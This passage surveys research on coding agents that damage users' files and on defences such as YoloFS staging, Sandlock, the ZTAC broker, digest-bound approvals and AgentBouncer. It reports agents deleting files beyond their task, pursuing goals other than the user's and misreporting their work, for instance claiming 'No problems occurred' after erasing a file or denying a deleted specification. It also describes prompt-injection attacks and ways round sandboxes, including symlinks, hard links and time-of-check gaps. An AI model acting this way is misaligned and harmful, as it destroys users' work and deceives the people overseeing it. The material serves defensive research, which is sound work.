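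The 40% of cases with permanent loss amount to about 72 reports. In another 27 reports, the researchers couldn't tell whether the loss was permanent. Including them would lower the share to 35% if none of those losses were permanent, or raise it to 48% if all were.

Many of the losses came from ordinary housekeeping. In one report, Claude Cowork copied a set of legal documents, but the files on the disk were empty placeholders for documents stored in iCloud. It then deleted the originals, and the user lost 110 documents. Another user asked Claude Code to remove a folder only if it was empty, but the agent deleted it with unique files still inside.

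An agent's own account of such a mistake is poor evidence. One agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. Another deleted the specification it was working from and then denied any knowledge of it.

### What caused the harm

Zhong and colleagues assigned each report to one or more causes:

| Cause | Reports | Failures within it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent program | 218 | Fixed rules that were too loose or too strict (130), rules on built-in tools that shell commands got round (77), command filters that missed the effect (52), sandboxes that blocked real work or left valuable files exposed (41) |
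| Model | 168 | Wrong action (130), instructions not followed (56), prompt injection (21) |
| User review | 105 | Automatic approval (80), requests that didn't show the effect (31) |

The three totals add up to 491, so a typical report involves more than one cause. For example, a model chooses the wrong command, the agent program has no rule against it, and the user has switched off approval requests.

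The wrong actions include 76 cases in which the model pursued a different goal from the user's, such as deleting years of teaching materials instead of archiving them. In 50 cases it went too far, and in 27 it used a tool incorrectly. One agent tried to delete a file named `~`, but the shell expands that character into the home folder's path, so the command deleted the home folder.

Better models should reduce all of these errors, but they can't fully fix the 28 cases in which the agent program lost the user's instruction when it condensed a long conversation.

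### What public complaints can't show

The study can't show how often agents damage files, because nobody knows how many sessions the 290 reports came from. Coding agents have millions of users, so the 158 confirmed incidents could mean that harm is very rare, or that it is more common but people seldom report it.

The study can't rank the products either. Claude Code has the most reports, but it may also have more users, or users who are more likely to file public issues. Some of the faults will have disappeared in later versions.

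The percentages have similar problems. The study probably overstates the share of permanent losses, because people are more likely to write about a lost home folder than about a file they quickly restored. It surely understates the share of harm that users never notice, because they can't report it. Security researchers supplied the cases in that category.

The figure of 218 for the agent program needs the most care. Most of the reports are GitHub issues, which people generally open to complain about the software. The collection includes complaints about approval requests that failed to appear and settings that had no effect, and these count against the agent program. The April version put the figure at 226, including 22 reports with no record of the changes, a category that the final version drops.

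The reports are much better evidence that particular failures happen outside the laboratory. For example, 77 reports describe shell commands getting around the rules on built-in tools.

### Undo features with gaps

Several agent programs already had some form of undo. In the April version, Zhong and colleagues found that Claude Code, Cursor and Copilot could roll back changes made with their built-in file tools but not changes made by shell commands, which caused 65% of the damage in the study. Gemini CLI and OpenCode used a hidden Git repository, and Codex had no rollback.

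*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent, OpenDev, that uses both methods. OpenDev logs every file that its own tools create, change or delete, so that one command can reverse the latest operation. It also takes a Git snapshot at each step that modifies files, which can record changes that the log misses.

Git is an unreliable way to undo an agent's changes when the agent has wide access. It doesn't normally track files outside the project or files the user has told it to ignore, which often include large files and passwords. It also keeps its history in `.git`, which the agent may be able to delete. One user lost two days of work when Claude Code ran a Git command that reset the project and discarded all uncommitted changes.

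Some file systems, such as ZFS and Btrfs, can take snapshots of everything they store. But users would have to move their files to a disk in that format, and restoring a whole snapshot may discard work they did after it was taken. A *union file system*, such as Linux's OverlayFS, puts a writable layer over a read-only original. This is close to staging, but renaming a large file means copying it, and each extra snapshot adds a layer that later operations have to search.

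### How YoloFS holds changes

YoloFS sits between the agent's commands and the computer's ordinary file system. It covers the whole disk, so a command can't avoid it by using a path outside the project. It keeps three things:

- A *file store*, which is a folder on the real disk with the contents of each new or changed file, under a number.
- An *override tree*, held in memory, which gives the current source of each changed path. The source can be a numbered file in the store, a file elsewhere on the real disk, or nothing if the agent has deleted it.
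- A *journal*, which lists the changes in order.

When a command first opens an existing file to change it, YoloFS copies the file into the store and lets the command change the copy. Deleting a file only marks its path as empty in the override tree. Renaming a folder of videos changes an entry in the tree and copies nothing.

Suppose Ana's agent runs `npm run clean` in `club-site`, and she has set these rules:

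```
/home/ana              write-ask   (reading allowed, writing needs approval)
/home/ana/.npm         allow
/home/ana/.ssh         deny
/home/ana/club-site    allow
```

The most specific rule for a path applies. The "clean" script is supposed to delete a folder of temporary files, `cache`, but it also resets `settings.yaml` to default values and tries to change her code editor's settings:

```
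npm run clean
  delete     club-site/cache                   staged
  overwrite  club-site/settings.yaml           staged
  write      ~/.config/editor/settings.json    waits; Ana refuses it
snapshot

list of changes for the agent
  Deleted    club-site/cache
  Modified   club-site/settings.yaml
  Blocked    write to ~/.config/editor/settings.json
```

Nothing on Ana's real disk has changed. If she opens `settings.yaml` in her own editor, she gets the old version, with the season set to 2026. When the agent runs another command, it works with the reset version and no `cache` folder, so the agent can test its work as if the changes were real.

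The agent may recognise from the list that a clean-up command shouldn't have changed `settings.yaml`, and undo the command. If it doesn't, the change stays in the store until Ana reviews the session. She can then *commit* the changes to the real files, *abort* to discard them, or leave them for later. The agent can't commit anything itself, because YoloFS rejects commit requests from any process running inside it.

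Committing and aborting apply to the whole session, as Zhong and colleagues describe them. If Ana wants the agent's other work but not the reset settings, somebody has to repair the staged copy of `settings.yaml` before she commits. She should also avoid editing that file during the session because, from the paper's description, a commit would overwrite her version with the agent's. The researchers leave conflicts between agents to other software.

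### Going back and forward

YoloFS takes a snapshot after every command by adding a marker to the journal. Each marker starts a new *generation*. If the agent later changes a staged file from an earlier generation, YoloFS copies the file first, so the older version stays available.

Returning to a snapshot doesn't delete what came after it. Suppose the agent undoes `npm run clean`, makes a worse attempt of its own, and then decides that the original command was nearly right:

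```
part 0   agent edits index.html                      in use
         snapshot
part 1   npm run clean                               in use again
         return to the snapshot
part 2   agent deletes temporary files one by one    abandoned
         return to the state after part 1
part 3   agent restores settings.yaml                in use
```

YoloFS builds the current state by replaying parts 0, 1 and 3 of the journal and skipping part 2, which holds the abandoned work. Ana can still inspect part 2 when she reviews the session. An ordinary ZFS rollback would have discarded it, including the evidence of what the agent did wrong.

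File operations don't slow down as snapshots accumulate, because they use only the current override tree. YoloFS reads the older history only when somebody inspects it, returns to an earlier snapshot, or commits.

### Asking at the moment of access

When a command tries to write to Ana's editor settings, Codex or Claude Code might ask to rerun the whole command without a sandbox. YoloFS instead pauses the part of the program that tried to write and shows Ana the path, the operation and the program's name. If she agrees, the program continues from the same point, with access to that one file. If she doesn't answer in time, YoloFS denies the write.

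Her answer can also become a rule for the path, which then applies to any program the agent starts. A rule for a command is often harder to reuse. In the researchers' tests, Codex sometimes wrapped a simple edit in a script of up to 330 characters, and a saved approval for that exact text would probably never match again.

Ana still can't compare the old and new text when she gets the request, because a program asks to open a file before it writes anything. She could allow the write, since YoloFS will stage it, and judge the result at the end.

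Zhong and colleagues connected YoloFS to Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini CLI through hooks that run each of the agent's commands inside it. These hooks may not cover the agents' built-in file tools, which don't run as separate commands. The April version also describes running the whole agent inside YoloFS, which should cover those tools too.

### Eleven commands with hidden side effects

In the first experiment, the researchers tested whether an agent would notice damage that a command's name didn't suggest. They wrote 11 projects of 10 to 41 lines. In each, a routine command such as a build or a code check also did something destructive, like deleting the source files.

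The researchers ran Claude Code 2.1.45 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without YoloFS. For comparison, they ran Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, Copilot CLI with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Gemini CLI with a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. A test program operated each agent through a simulated terminal and answered its approval requests according to a fixed policy. Nobody told the agents to look for destructive changes.

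Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. In the other, it decompiled the program, found the problem and asked the user. Copilot also failed 10 tasks and asked about one. Gemini failed nine and couldn't run the command in the other two. Codex's sandbox blocked the commands. Codex then asked to run them outside the sandbox, but the researchers didn't count these requests as successes because they gave only the command and not its hidden effect.

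With YoloFS, Claude Code undid the damage itself in eight tasks and accepted it in three:

| Where the side effect was | Tasks | Undone by the agent | Left for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one readable script | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| In a script that a build file calls | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Behind three or more layers of scripts | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| In a compiled program without source code | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Hiding the side effect deeper made no obvious difference, presumably because the agent judged a list of changed files without having to understand the script first. For example, when a code check deleted two files, Claude Code found this odd for such a tool and rolled back to the snapshot.

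In the three tasks Claude Code got wrong, the damage looked like part of the task. One script copied the source files to a deployment folder and deleted the originals. Claude Code noticed this but took it for normal deployment. An installer replaced the project's settings with default ones, and a repair tool reset two settings files. A list of changes isn't enough in such cases, because the agent also has to know what the user wanted to keep.

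*Benchmark methodology and results*, on the YoloFS website, counts all 11 tasks as damage caught, which is too generous. In the three remaining tasks, the real files were safe only because the changes were still waiting for review, and no person took part in the experiment. The studies of approval requests give little reason to assume that a tired user would have noticed the deleted folder.

The sample is also small. With eight successes in 11 tasks, the true rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 94%, even if the tasks were a random selection of harmful commands. The lists of changes were short because the projects were tiny, whereas a build in a large project may change thousands of files. The researchers didn't test a list of changes without the ability to undo them, so we don't know how much each feature helped. Newer models might do better both with and without YoloFS.

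### 112 routine tasks

The second experiment measured how often the agents needed the user's input during ordinary work. Each of the 112 tasks asked for one file operation, such as copying or deleting, on a path that was inside the project, outside it or reached through a symbolic link. The test program always allowed the action and chose "don't ask again" when that option was available.

| | Tasks completed | Tool calls per task | User interactions per task |
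|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.9 | 2.2 |

YoloFS cut Claude Code's interactions from 0.9 to 0.4 per task without reducing its success rate. YoloFS needed none for work inside the project and about one for each task outside it. Codex needed equally few interactions and completed every task, but it often had to run a command twice, first inside its sandbox and then outside.

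The count for YoloFS includes requests for access but not the final review. If Ana started a new session for each small task, she would make one more decision each time, which would bring the average to 1.4. In a long session, one final review covers many commands, but she has more changes to check at once.

The tasks were much simpler than real work, which often needs dozens of commands and several programs. The researchers also told every agent to use shell commands, to make the comparison fair. In normal use, an agent would make many of these edits with its built-in tools, which might change the number of approval requests.

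In a test that set up the Linux kernel's source code, built it and applied a series of changes, YoloFS took about as long as the ordinary file system, plus 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files. OverlayFS was 18% slower than YoloFS. Reviewing the files would take much longer than committing them. A list of 100,000 files is too long to read in full, so Ana would have to rely on a summary or look only at the files she cares about.

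### What staging can't take back

Discarding a session restores the files, but if a command has already read Ana's login key and sent it to somebody, that person still has it. YoloFS therefore has to ask Ana or refuse access before a command reads the key, which is why her rules deny access to `.ssh`.

Path rules don't help much with a secret in a folder the agent needs. If `club-site` contains a file of passwords, the folder's "allow" rule covers that file too. Ana could deny access to the file with a narrower rule, but only if she knew it was there. YoloFS doesn't restrict the network, so she would still need the network limits of an ordinary sandbox.

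The same goes for anything else that happens outside the staged files. Aborting the session would not undo a command that published the club's website, emailed its members or deleted a record from an online database. A command could also change the real disk through a background service that was already running outside YoloFS.

Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Fork, Explore, Commit*, propose holding such actions back until the user commits. This could work well for an email, which can wait an hour, but it would be much harder for a package download, because the command can't continue until the server replies.

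Staging also stops protecting the files once Ana commits. If she finds out a week later that the agent damaged a spreadsheet, she needs a backup.

### Staging without administrator rights

YoloFS runs inside the Linux kernel and supports versions 6.8 and 7.0. Installing such software normally takes administrator rights, which many people don't have on a work computer. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox that can hold back changes without those rights.

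Sandlock uses Landlock for fixed folder limits and seccomp for staging. Seccomp can filter system calls, or pause one and pass it to another process, called a *supervisor*, which can find out the file's name. Sandlock's supervisor redirects writes to copies in a separate folder. When the command reads a file, it gets the copy if one exists and the original otherwise. This is called *copy-on-write* because Sandlock copies a file only when something changes it.

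When the command ends, Sandlock can apply the changes, discard them or keep them for inspection. It normally applies them if the command succeeds and discards them if the command fails, according to Docs.rs' *sandlock-cli 0.8.3*, the manual for Sandlock's command-line version. This protects Ana from a script that stops halfway, but not from the "clean" script, which resets her settings and finishes without an error.

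She could do a dry run first, which lists the changes and then discards them. In simplified form:

```
sandlock run --dry-run --workdir . -w . -r /usr -r /lib -r /bin -r /etc -- npm run clean

D  cache
M  settings.yaml
```

If she approves the list, the command has to run again to change the real files, and the second run may not do the same thing. It will also resend any message it sent over the network. Keeping the changes from the first run for inspection is safer.

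Unlike YoloFS, Sandlock doesn't let Ana decide about an unexpected path while a command waits. A program that embeds Sandlock can pause certain operations and make its own decision, but Sandlock deliberately doesn't give it file paths. Another part of the command could change the path between the check and the access, so Sandlock leaves decisions about paths to Landlock.

Wang and Zheng measured about 5 milliseconds of extra start-up time on a laptop-class processor. The whole run took about 6 milliseconds, and Docker was roughly 44 times slower. They also ran Redis, a database that works mainly in memory, and found no measurable slowdown.

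Neither test measures the delay from staging file changes, which depends on how often the supervisor has to intervene. The closest measurement is for network messages, where a short exchange took 55 microseconds through the supervisor instead of 20. If each file operation also took an extra 35 microseconds, a build with 100,000 of them would take 3.5 seconds longer. The actual delay could be quite different, because staging a file may also involve copying it.

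Sandlock can instead use BranchFS, a separate file system by the same researchers that also works without administrator rights. In their own tests, it created a staging area in about 0.3 milliseconds, whether the folder held 100 files or 10,000. Committing one megabyte of changes took 2.1 milliseconds.

Zhong and colleagues got much worse results from BranchFS. It added more than two minutes to a 20-second build of the Linux kernel, and a bug then stopped the test. The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. Wang and Zheng timed creating and committing staging areas, and reading and writing one large file. A build instead opens and creates thousands of small files, and Zhong and colleagues found BranchFS more than 20 times slower than the other file systems at such operations.

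BranchFS also fails to hold some writes made through symbolic links. If a link in `club-site` gives the full path of a file outside the staging area, writing through the link changes the real file immediately, unless another limit blocks the write. Aborting the session won't undo the change.

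## Late 2026: Tying each decision to the file that will change

A write through a symbolic link can escape a staging area because the link and the file it leads to are in different folders. Workspace limits, file rules and approval requests have the same weakness because they usually identify a file by its path, but the operating system changes whatever file the path leads to at the moment of the write. Security researchers found gaps of this kind in several deployed coding agents in 2026.

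Two research systems move the check much closer to the write. Zero-Trust Agent Cells, from October, makes sure the file it changes is the one it checked, but blocks some ordinary work. AgentBouncer, from November, allows nearly all ordinary work but relies on a model's judgement.

### One file, several names

On macOS and Linux, the file system gives each file an *inode number*. The file's name is stored separately, in a folder that lists names and the inode number each one leads to. A file can therefore have several names, and the same name can lead to different files at different times.

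Suppose Ana uses a Mac and has a rule that the agent must not change `settings.yaml`. All of these paths might work in `club-site`:

```
path in the request     what a write would change
settings.yaml           file 4101
SETTINGS.YAML           file 4101, because the disk ignores letter case
season.yaml             file 4101, through a hard link
latest.yaml             file 4101, through a symbolic link
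editor/settings.json    a file in Ana's home folder, through a symbolic link
```

A check that uses only the path's text would protect the file under its first name but not under the other three. It would also treat the last path as part of the workspace.

The usual fix is to *resolve* the path, which means following it on the disk to its real location, and then check the result. UT Austin's course slides *Permissions and sandboxing* give a short function that joins the requested path to the allowed folder, resolves it, and refuses the request if the result lies outside that folder. The slides recommend keeping an operating-system sandbox underneath in case the check fails.

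Resolving a path follows its symbolic links. On macOS, it also corrects the letter case of an existing file's name, because the system returns the spelling stored on the disk. A file that doesn't exist yet has no stored spelling, so a rule that protects `.vscode` must also match `.VSCODE`.

Hard links are more difficult to handle. A *hard link* is a second name for the same file, and neither name points to the other, so resolving `season.yaml` returns `season.yaml`. The file system counts each file's names, so a program can tell that another name exists but can't easily find out what it is.

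The file that a path leads to can still change between the check and the write. The function in the slides returns a path, and the program then opens the file in a separate step. If something replaces a folder on that path with a link before the program opens the file, the program opens a different file from the one it checked. This is a *time-of-check to time-of-use* gap. An attacker would replace the folder deliberately, but a build script that rearranges folders could do so by accident.

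### Opening the file that was checked

*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) describes Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), a prototype for macOS. The agent program runs in a *cell*, a sandbox that prevents it from opening files in the workspace, starting other programs or using the network. It can only send requests to a *broker*, a separate trusted program that carries them out. The design assumes that an attacker completely controls the agent program, so it doesn't rely on any checks inside the cell.

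For a request that involves a file, the broker works roughly like this:

```
1. resolve    follow any links; the result must lie in the workspace
2. decide     apply the rules to the resolved path, ignoring letter case
3. open       go from the workspace down, one folder at a time, refusing links
4. confirm    check that this is the file found in step 1
5. act        read the file, or put a new version in its place
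```

The broker follows links in step 1 but refuses them in step 3. A resolved path shouldn't contain links, so if the broker finds one while opening the folders, something has changed since the check, and the request fails.

For a read, the broker confirms the file by comparing inode numbers. For a write, it saves the new contents in a temporary file in the folder it has reached, then renames that file over the old one. Renaming changes only the folder's list of names, so if somebody has turned `settings.yaml` into a symbolic link, the new file replaces the link and the file it pointed to is unchanged.

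Linux offers a shortcut for the third step. Linux manual pages' *openat2(2)* documents a system call that can refuse symbolic links in every part of a path, or refuse any path that leaves a given folder. Commey's broker uses an older option that covers only the last part of a path, so it has to open each folder separately. The manual advises developers to be careful about refusing all symbolic links, because they are widely used. Refusing only paths that leave the folder would suit most agents better, because relative links between files in `club-site` would still work and `editor/settings.json` would fail. Neither `openat2` option helps with hard links.

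ZTAC's broker asks for approval before reading a file with more than one name, since a rule may protect the file under a name the broker has no record of. Programs such as Python run in a Seatbelt sandbox, which recognises files only by path, so the broker won't start any program while the workspace contains a file with several names. This is safe, but it also blocks programs when the extra names are harmless. For example, Git creates harmless hard links when somebody copies a repository from another folder on the same disk, and ZTAC would then refuse to run any program.

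The broker generates the Seatbelt profile from the same rules it applies to direct requests. The profile denies any access that would need approval if requested directly, because a running program has no way to request approval. For example, a Python script can't write an editor task, but the agent can request the same write directly and wait for a decision.

### An approval for one request on one file

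An approval has the same weakness as a rule if it records only the text of the request. In an early version of ZTAC, an agent could get approval to read a harmless file and then change what the approved name led to. Commey fixed this by tying each approval to the resolved file as well. Suppose `club-site/config` is a link to the project's `.vscode` folder, and the agent asks to change a file through it. The record would contain something like this:

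```
agent session    the one that sent the request
tool             write a file
parameters       path config/tasks.json, and the exact new contents
resolved file    .vscode/tasks.json, file 5210
valid for        ten minutes
uses             one
```

Ana sees the resolved path, not just the name the agent chose. If she approves, the agent resends the request with the approval's identifier. The broker then resolves the path again and checks every item in the record. The approval fails if the link now leads elsewhere, if another file has replaced the old one, or if the agent has changed the new contents. If the file doesn't exist yet, the record says so, and the approval fails if one appears in the meantime.

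Approvals for Git commits need more than a file number. An agent first *stages* changes, meaning it selects what the next commit will contain, and it could stage something else after Ana has approved. The record therefore includes the current version of the project, the current branch and the staged changes. Commey doesn't guarantee the same protection for merging or switching branches, which can depend on other branches and on unstaged files.

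Claude Code already does part of this when it rechecks a link before an edit. But its saved approvals for shell commands can last for months, while ZTAC's approvals can't be reused even for an identical request a minute later. With ZTAC, Ana gets much more certainty about each approval but has more requests to answer. The number is slightly reduced by one exception, which lets the agent read back a sensitive file it wrote without asking, as long as nobody has changed the contents.

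### 74 scripted attacks

Commey tested the design with 74 scripted attacks and checked the actual result of each, such as whether a file outside the workspace had changed. He compared the design with an *allowlist*, which permits only listed tools and commands, and with the same allowlist plus a sandbox around shell commands. With no defence, every attack succeeded.

| Type of attack | Attacks | Succeeded against allowlist | Succeeded against allowlist and command sandbox | Succeeded against ZTAC | Held by ZTAC for approval |
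|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File access | 15 | 11 | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Running programs | 21 | 18 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Files that other programs run later | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Network | 9 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Forged or repeated requests | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Misused approvals | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent program acting without the broker | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 74 | 66 | 56 | 2 | 14 |

Of the command sandbox's 56 failures, 21 come from the last three attack types, which the comparison system had no means of stopping because it didn't verify who sent a request, had no approval step, and left the agent program itself unconfined. The difference is still very large among the other 53 attacks, of which 45 succeeded against the allowlist, 35 against the allowlist with a sandbox, and two against ZTAC. The sandbox was also Commey's imitation of the ones in deployed products, and it lacked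 some protections that Codex and Claude Code have, such as the read-only `.git` folder in Codex.

The third row matters most for a workspace limit because the planted files can all be inside the folder the agent may write to. ZTAC blocked three of these attacks and held five for approval.

The two successful attacks hid a secret in traffic to a permitted site. No check on files could have stopped them once the agent could read the secret.

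ZTAC's result also counts the 14 requests it held as failed attacks because nobody approved them. A user who approved everything without reading would let most of them through, and Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Showing `.vscode/tasks.json` instead of a link's harmless name should help, but Commey didn't test it on people.

Commey also removed the defences one at a time. Five more attacks succeeded without resolved paths, and two more succeeded without approvals tied to the resolved file and the staged changes. Removing folder-by-folder opening made no difference by itself, because ZTAC also forbids the programs it runs from starting further processes, so none can keep running and swap a folder later. The swap succeeded in all ten trials when both folder-by-folder opening and the process ban were removed, and failed in all ten when either was kept.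 Most agents have to let programs start other programs, so folder-by-folder opening would be much more important for them than this test suggests.

Commey found eight flaws in ZTAC while building the tests and reviewing the code, and fixed them all. Seven were mismatches between a name and a file. For instance, one rule protected everything inside a folder but not the folder's own name, so a rename could get around it. Finding seven such mismatches in a system built specifically to avoid them is a little discouraging, and it suggests that agent programs with less careful checks have many more.

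### What ZTAC can't do

ZTAC completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations, such as editing a file or running tests. It completed only four of seven longer workflows, while the comparison systems completed all seven. The three it failed were setting up a virtual environment (a private set of Python tools for one project), running a build that starts other programs, and using a Git command that commits edited files without staging them first.

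The workflow result is the better guide to daily use, because one blocked step can stop a whole job. Ana's `npm run clean` would almost certainly fail, since npm has to start another process to run the script. Commey explains that ZTAC could permit this if it could guarantee that every process ends when the request does. Linux has a way to do that, but the prototype runs only on macOS.

The 46 operations also produced eight approval requests, or about one in six. At that rate, a session of 300 operations would produce around 50 requests, enough to reach the late stage of a session when Anthropic's testers refused few requests. Commey deliberately included sensitive files and commits in the workload, so a typical session might produce fewer.

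Speed is less of a problem. A request that does no work takes 4 milliseconds, and a small Python program takes 26 milliseconds instead of 8. But the broker handles requests one at a time, so one agent's long test run would delay any other agents' requests.

These results all come from one author, one small Python project and one Mac. The requests came from scripts, not from a working agent, and a simulated user approved everything in the tests of ordinary work. Commey wrote both the attacks and the defences, and reports that adding attacks kept revealing new ways to rename a file. The two successes in 74 therefore show that the design handles the problems Commey thought of, but they are much weaker evidence about other problems. The guarantee also holds only if nothing outside ZTAC changes the workspace during a request, so Ana's own editor could still cause a mismatch.

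Landlock cannot exclude protected files, so a Linux version would need a workaround. Commey suggests either giving each program a view of the workspace that omits those files or using a supervisor that makes some decisions during the run.

### When the approved file stays the same

An approval tied to one file may not cover other files that affect what a command does. Suppose Ana approves `npm run clean`, and the agent program records the contents of `package.json`, where npm finds the command. The agent can't change that command without a new approval. But the command runs `tidy.js`, and the approval stays valid even if that file changes.

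In *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, Hossen (2026) measured how often the other files used in a run change while the approved file stays the same, using 20 public code repositories. In each one, Hossen chose a file that somebody might approve, usually a list of steps for building or releasing software, and identified the other files the run would read. Of 5,251 recorded versions, 542 changed at least one of the files in the run. In 296 of those (55%), the approved file stayed the same, so checking that file alone would not have detected the change.

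These cases all came from developers doing ordinary work, not from attacks, so the gap is hard to dismiss as unusual. The share is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 36% to 71%. Hossen also selected only cases in which the run reads several files, and many of Ana's commands would be simpler.

Hossen proposes tying the approval to every project file that the run will read. The checking program computes a *digest* of each of these files, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file's contents do. In these repositories, about one version in ten would have required a new approval. Tying the approval to a snapshot of the whole project is simpler and safer for a single run, but any edit to the project then cancels the approval, so this can't work for a permission that Ana wants to keep for weeks.

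Listing the right files is harder than computing the digests. When Hossen asked Codex and Claude Code to do both, they included all the necessary files in 59 of 62 runs. But they sometimes chose different sets of files for the same task, and two of the three incomplete records left out every file that described what the run would set up. Nothing in those records showed that they were incomplete. Hossen therefore recommends that the approval system compute the digests itself and treat the agent's list only as a proposal, to be checked against a source such as the build tool's record of its inputs.

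### Deciding while a command waits

A long-running command may touch hundreds of files that nobody could have listed beforehand. Joos and Pradel (2026), in *AgentBouncer*, describe a system for Linux that lets the command start and then decides on each access as it happens. When a program tries to open, rename or delete a file, the kernel holds the system call and passes it to AgentBouncer, which runs separately from the command. AgentBouncer then goes through four steps:

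```
1. Has the model decided on this exact access before?    reuse the answer
2. Does a preset rule cover it?                          apply the rule
3. Has the model already cleared the whole folder?       allow
4. None of these                                         ask the model
```

AgentBouncer comes with 60 preset rules, which allow routine actions such as reading the shared libraries that every program needs. Users can add rules that deny access. Saved answers apply only until the current task ends.

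In the fourth step, the model gets the user's task, the current tool call, the agent's stated reason for it, and the requested access. It doesn't get the output of earlier tools, which may contain a prompt injection. It judges whether the access is necessary for the task and whether it is safe:

- If the access is unsafe, the model denies it, however necessary it seems.
- If it is safe and clearly necessary, the model allows it.
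- If its purpose is unclear, the model has to be more certain that it is safe.

Unlike a fixed rule for `~/.bashrc`, this lets the model allow a write for one task and deny the same write for another. If Ana asks the agent to make a newly installed program available in her terminal, adding a line to `~/.bashrc` is part of the job. If she asks it to correct a web page, the same write has no good explanation, and the model should deny it.

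A denied system call returns a permission error. The command can often continue without that one file, and when it finishes, the agent gets a list of what AgentBouncer denied, all without involving Ana.

Asking a model about every access would be impractical. A typical task in the tests involved 28,167 access decisions, and Joos and Pradel estimate that having the model make nearly all of them would take more than 25 hours and cost about $13. Because the preset rules and saved answers handled the rest, the model made an average of only 7.8 decisions per task.

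### How well AgentBouncer worked

Joos and Pradel created 340 attacks by combining 85 harmful goals, such as overwriting credentials, with four ways of delivering them to an agent. The malicious instruction or code could be in the task description, one of the agent's tools, a script already on the computer, or the project itself. During each attack, the agent was trying to fix a real software bug. The table shows the results for AgentBouncer and four earlier defences. The last two columns come from runs without an attack.

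| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed | Harmless tool calls that failed because of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 71.5% | 0% |
| AgentSpec: fixed rules for tool calls | 28.8% | 63.5% | 25.9% |
| Llama Guard: a model that classifies each tool call | 11.5% | 1.2% | 71.6% |
| Drift: a model that compares tool calls with a plan | 83.5% | 67.1% | 1.0% |
| AgentSentinel: a model that reviews actions just after they happen | 33.8% | 76.5% | 2.5% |
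| AgentBouncer | 10.6% | 72.9% | 0.25% |
| AgentBouncer with preset rules only | 0% | 8.2% | 13.9% |

The difference between 71.5% and 72.9% is too small to show that AgentBouncer helps the agent with its work, but AgentBouncer clearly doesn't hinder it much. Llama Guard stopped nearly as many attacks only by refusing most of what the agent tried to do.

Drift failed because it examined the tool call, which looked normal in most of these attacks. Shell commands are hard to check for the same reason. One test tool did the job it advertised and also tried to delete a system file. AgentBouncer blocked the deletion, and the tool still finished its job. AgentSentinel also detected the deletion, but it stopped the program only after the file was gone.

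The last row shows what the model contributes. With only the preset rules, no attack succeeded, but the agent couldn't save its changes to the project either. Joos and Pradel could have written more permissive rules for this one kind of task, but not for every task a user might think of.

AgentBouncer added 47 seconds and less than half a cent in model costs to tasks that otherwise took about a minute. This seems acceptable for work that Ana leaves running in the background, but it would be irritating if she were waiting for each command.

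### Where it went wrong

Thirty-six attacks succeeded. Most were only a step towards harm, such as reading a possibly sensitive file and doing nothing further with it. No attack succeeded in 11 of the 17 categories.

A more serious weakness is that the model isn't given what a program is going to write. Of 20 attempts to add malicious code to `~/.bashrc`, five succeeded, because the model was given only the path and the fact that a program was trying to write there. Joos and Pradel suggest giving it the new contents too. That would take some work, because AgentBouncer would have to hold the write itself as well as the earlier request to open the file.

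Two attacks succeeded because of a saved answer. In one, the model had allowed a harmless read and at the same time approved access to a whole system folder, which the attack later used. Users make the same mistake when they choose "don't ask again" for too broad a pattern. Saved answers can also become outdated. If the model allows a script to run and somebody then rewrites it, AgentBouncer will let the new version start, although it still checks the files the new version tries to use.

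Attacks also succeeded more often when the task description included a justification (14% of the time, twice the rate of other attacks).

False alarms were more common than the last column of the table suggests, but they rarely mattered. In runs without an attack, AgentBouncer wrongly denied something in 3.4% of tool calls, and only about one in 13 of those calls failed. In runs with attacks, most false alarms involved `/etc/passwd`, which lists the computer's accounts. The `ls` command reads it to show who owns each file, and if it can't read the file, it shows a number instead of a name.

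The tests used one agent program, mini-swe-agent, in isolated Linux containers. When Joos and Pradel repeated them with another model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, as both the agent and the judge, attacks succeeded 7.6% of the time, so the result doesn't depend on one company's model. The tests provide little evidence about accidental damage in the project folder. AgentBouncer instructs the model to allow access to files in the workspace, so if the "clean" script resets `settings.yaml`, the model will probably allow it.

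Holding a system call also doesn't guarantee that its target file will stay the same, because the program can change the path while the call waits. Sandlock leaves decisions about paths to Landlock for this reason. AgentBouncer appears to use the kernel feature that passes held calls to another process. The Linux manual page for that feature, *seccomp_unotify(2)*, strongly warns developers not to base security decisions on it.

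When a program asks to open a file, a supervisor can avoid the problem by opening the file itself, checking it, and handing the open file to the program, so the program never uses the path. AgentBouncer needs Linux 5.14, which added a way to do this handover in one step, so it may already work this way, but Joos and Pradel don't discuss the warning.

The manual advises letting a call continue only if another mechanism would block it after a dangerous change. Ana could get that protection by running the command in an ordinary sandbox that allows writes only in `club-site`, with AgentBouncer deciding what happens inside the sandbox. A last-moment change to the path could then damage only files in that folder. But AgentBouncer could no longer allow a change to `~/.bashrc`, even one she had asked for.
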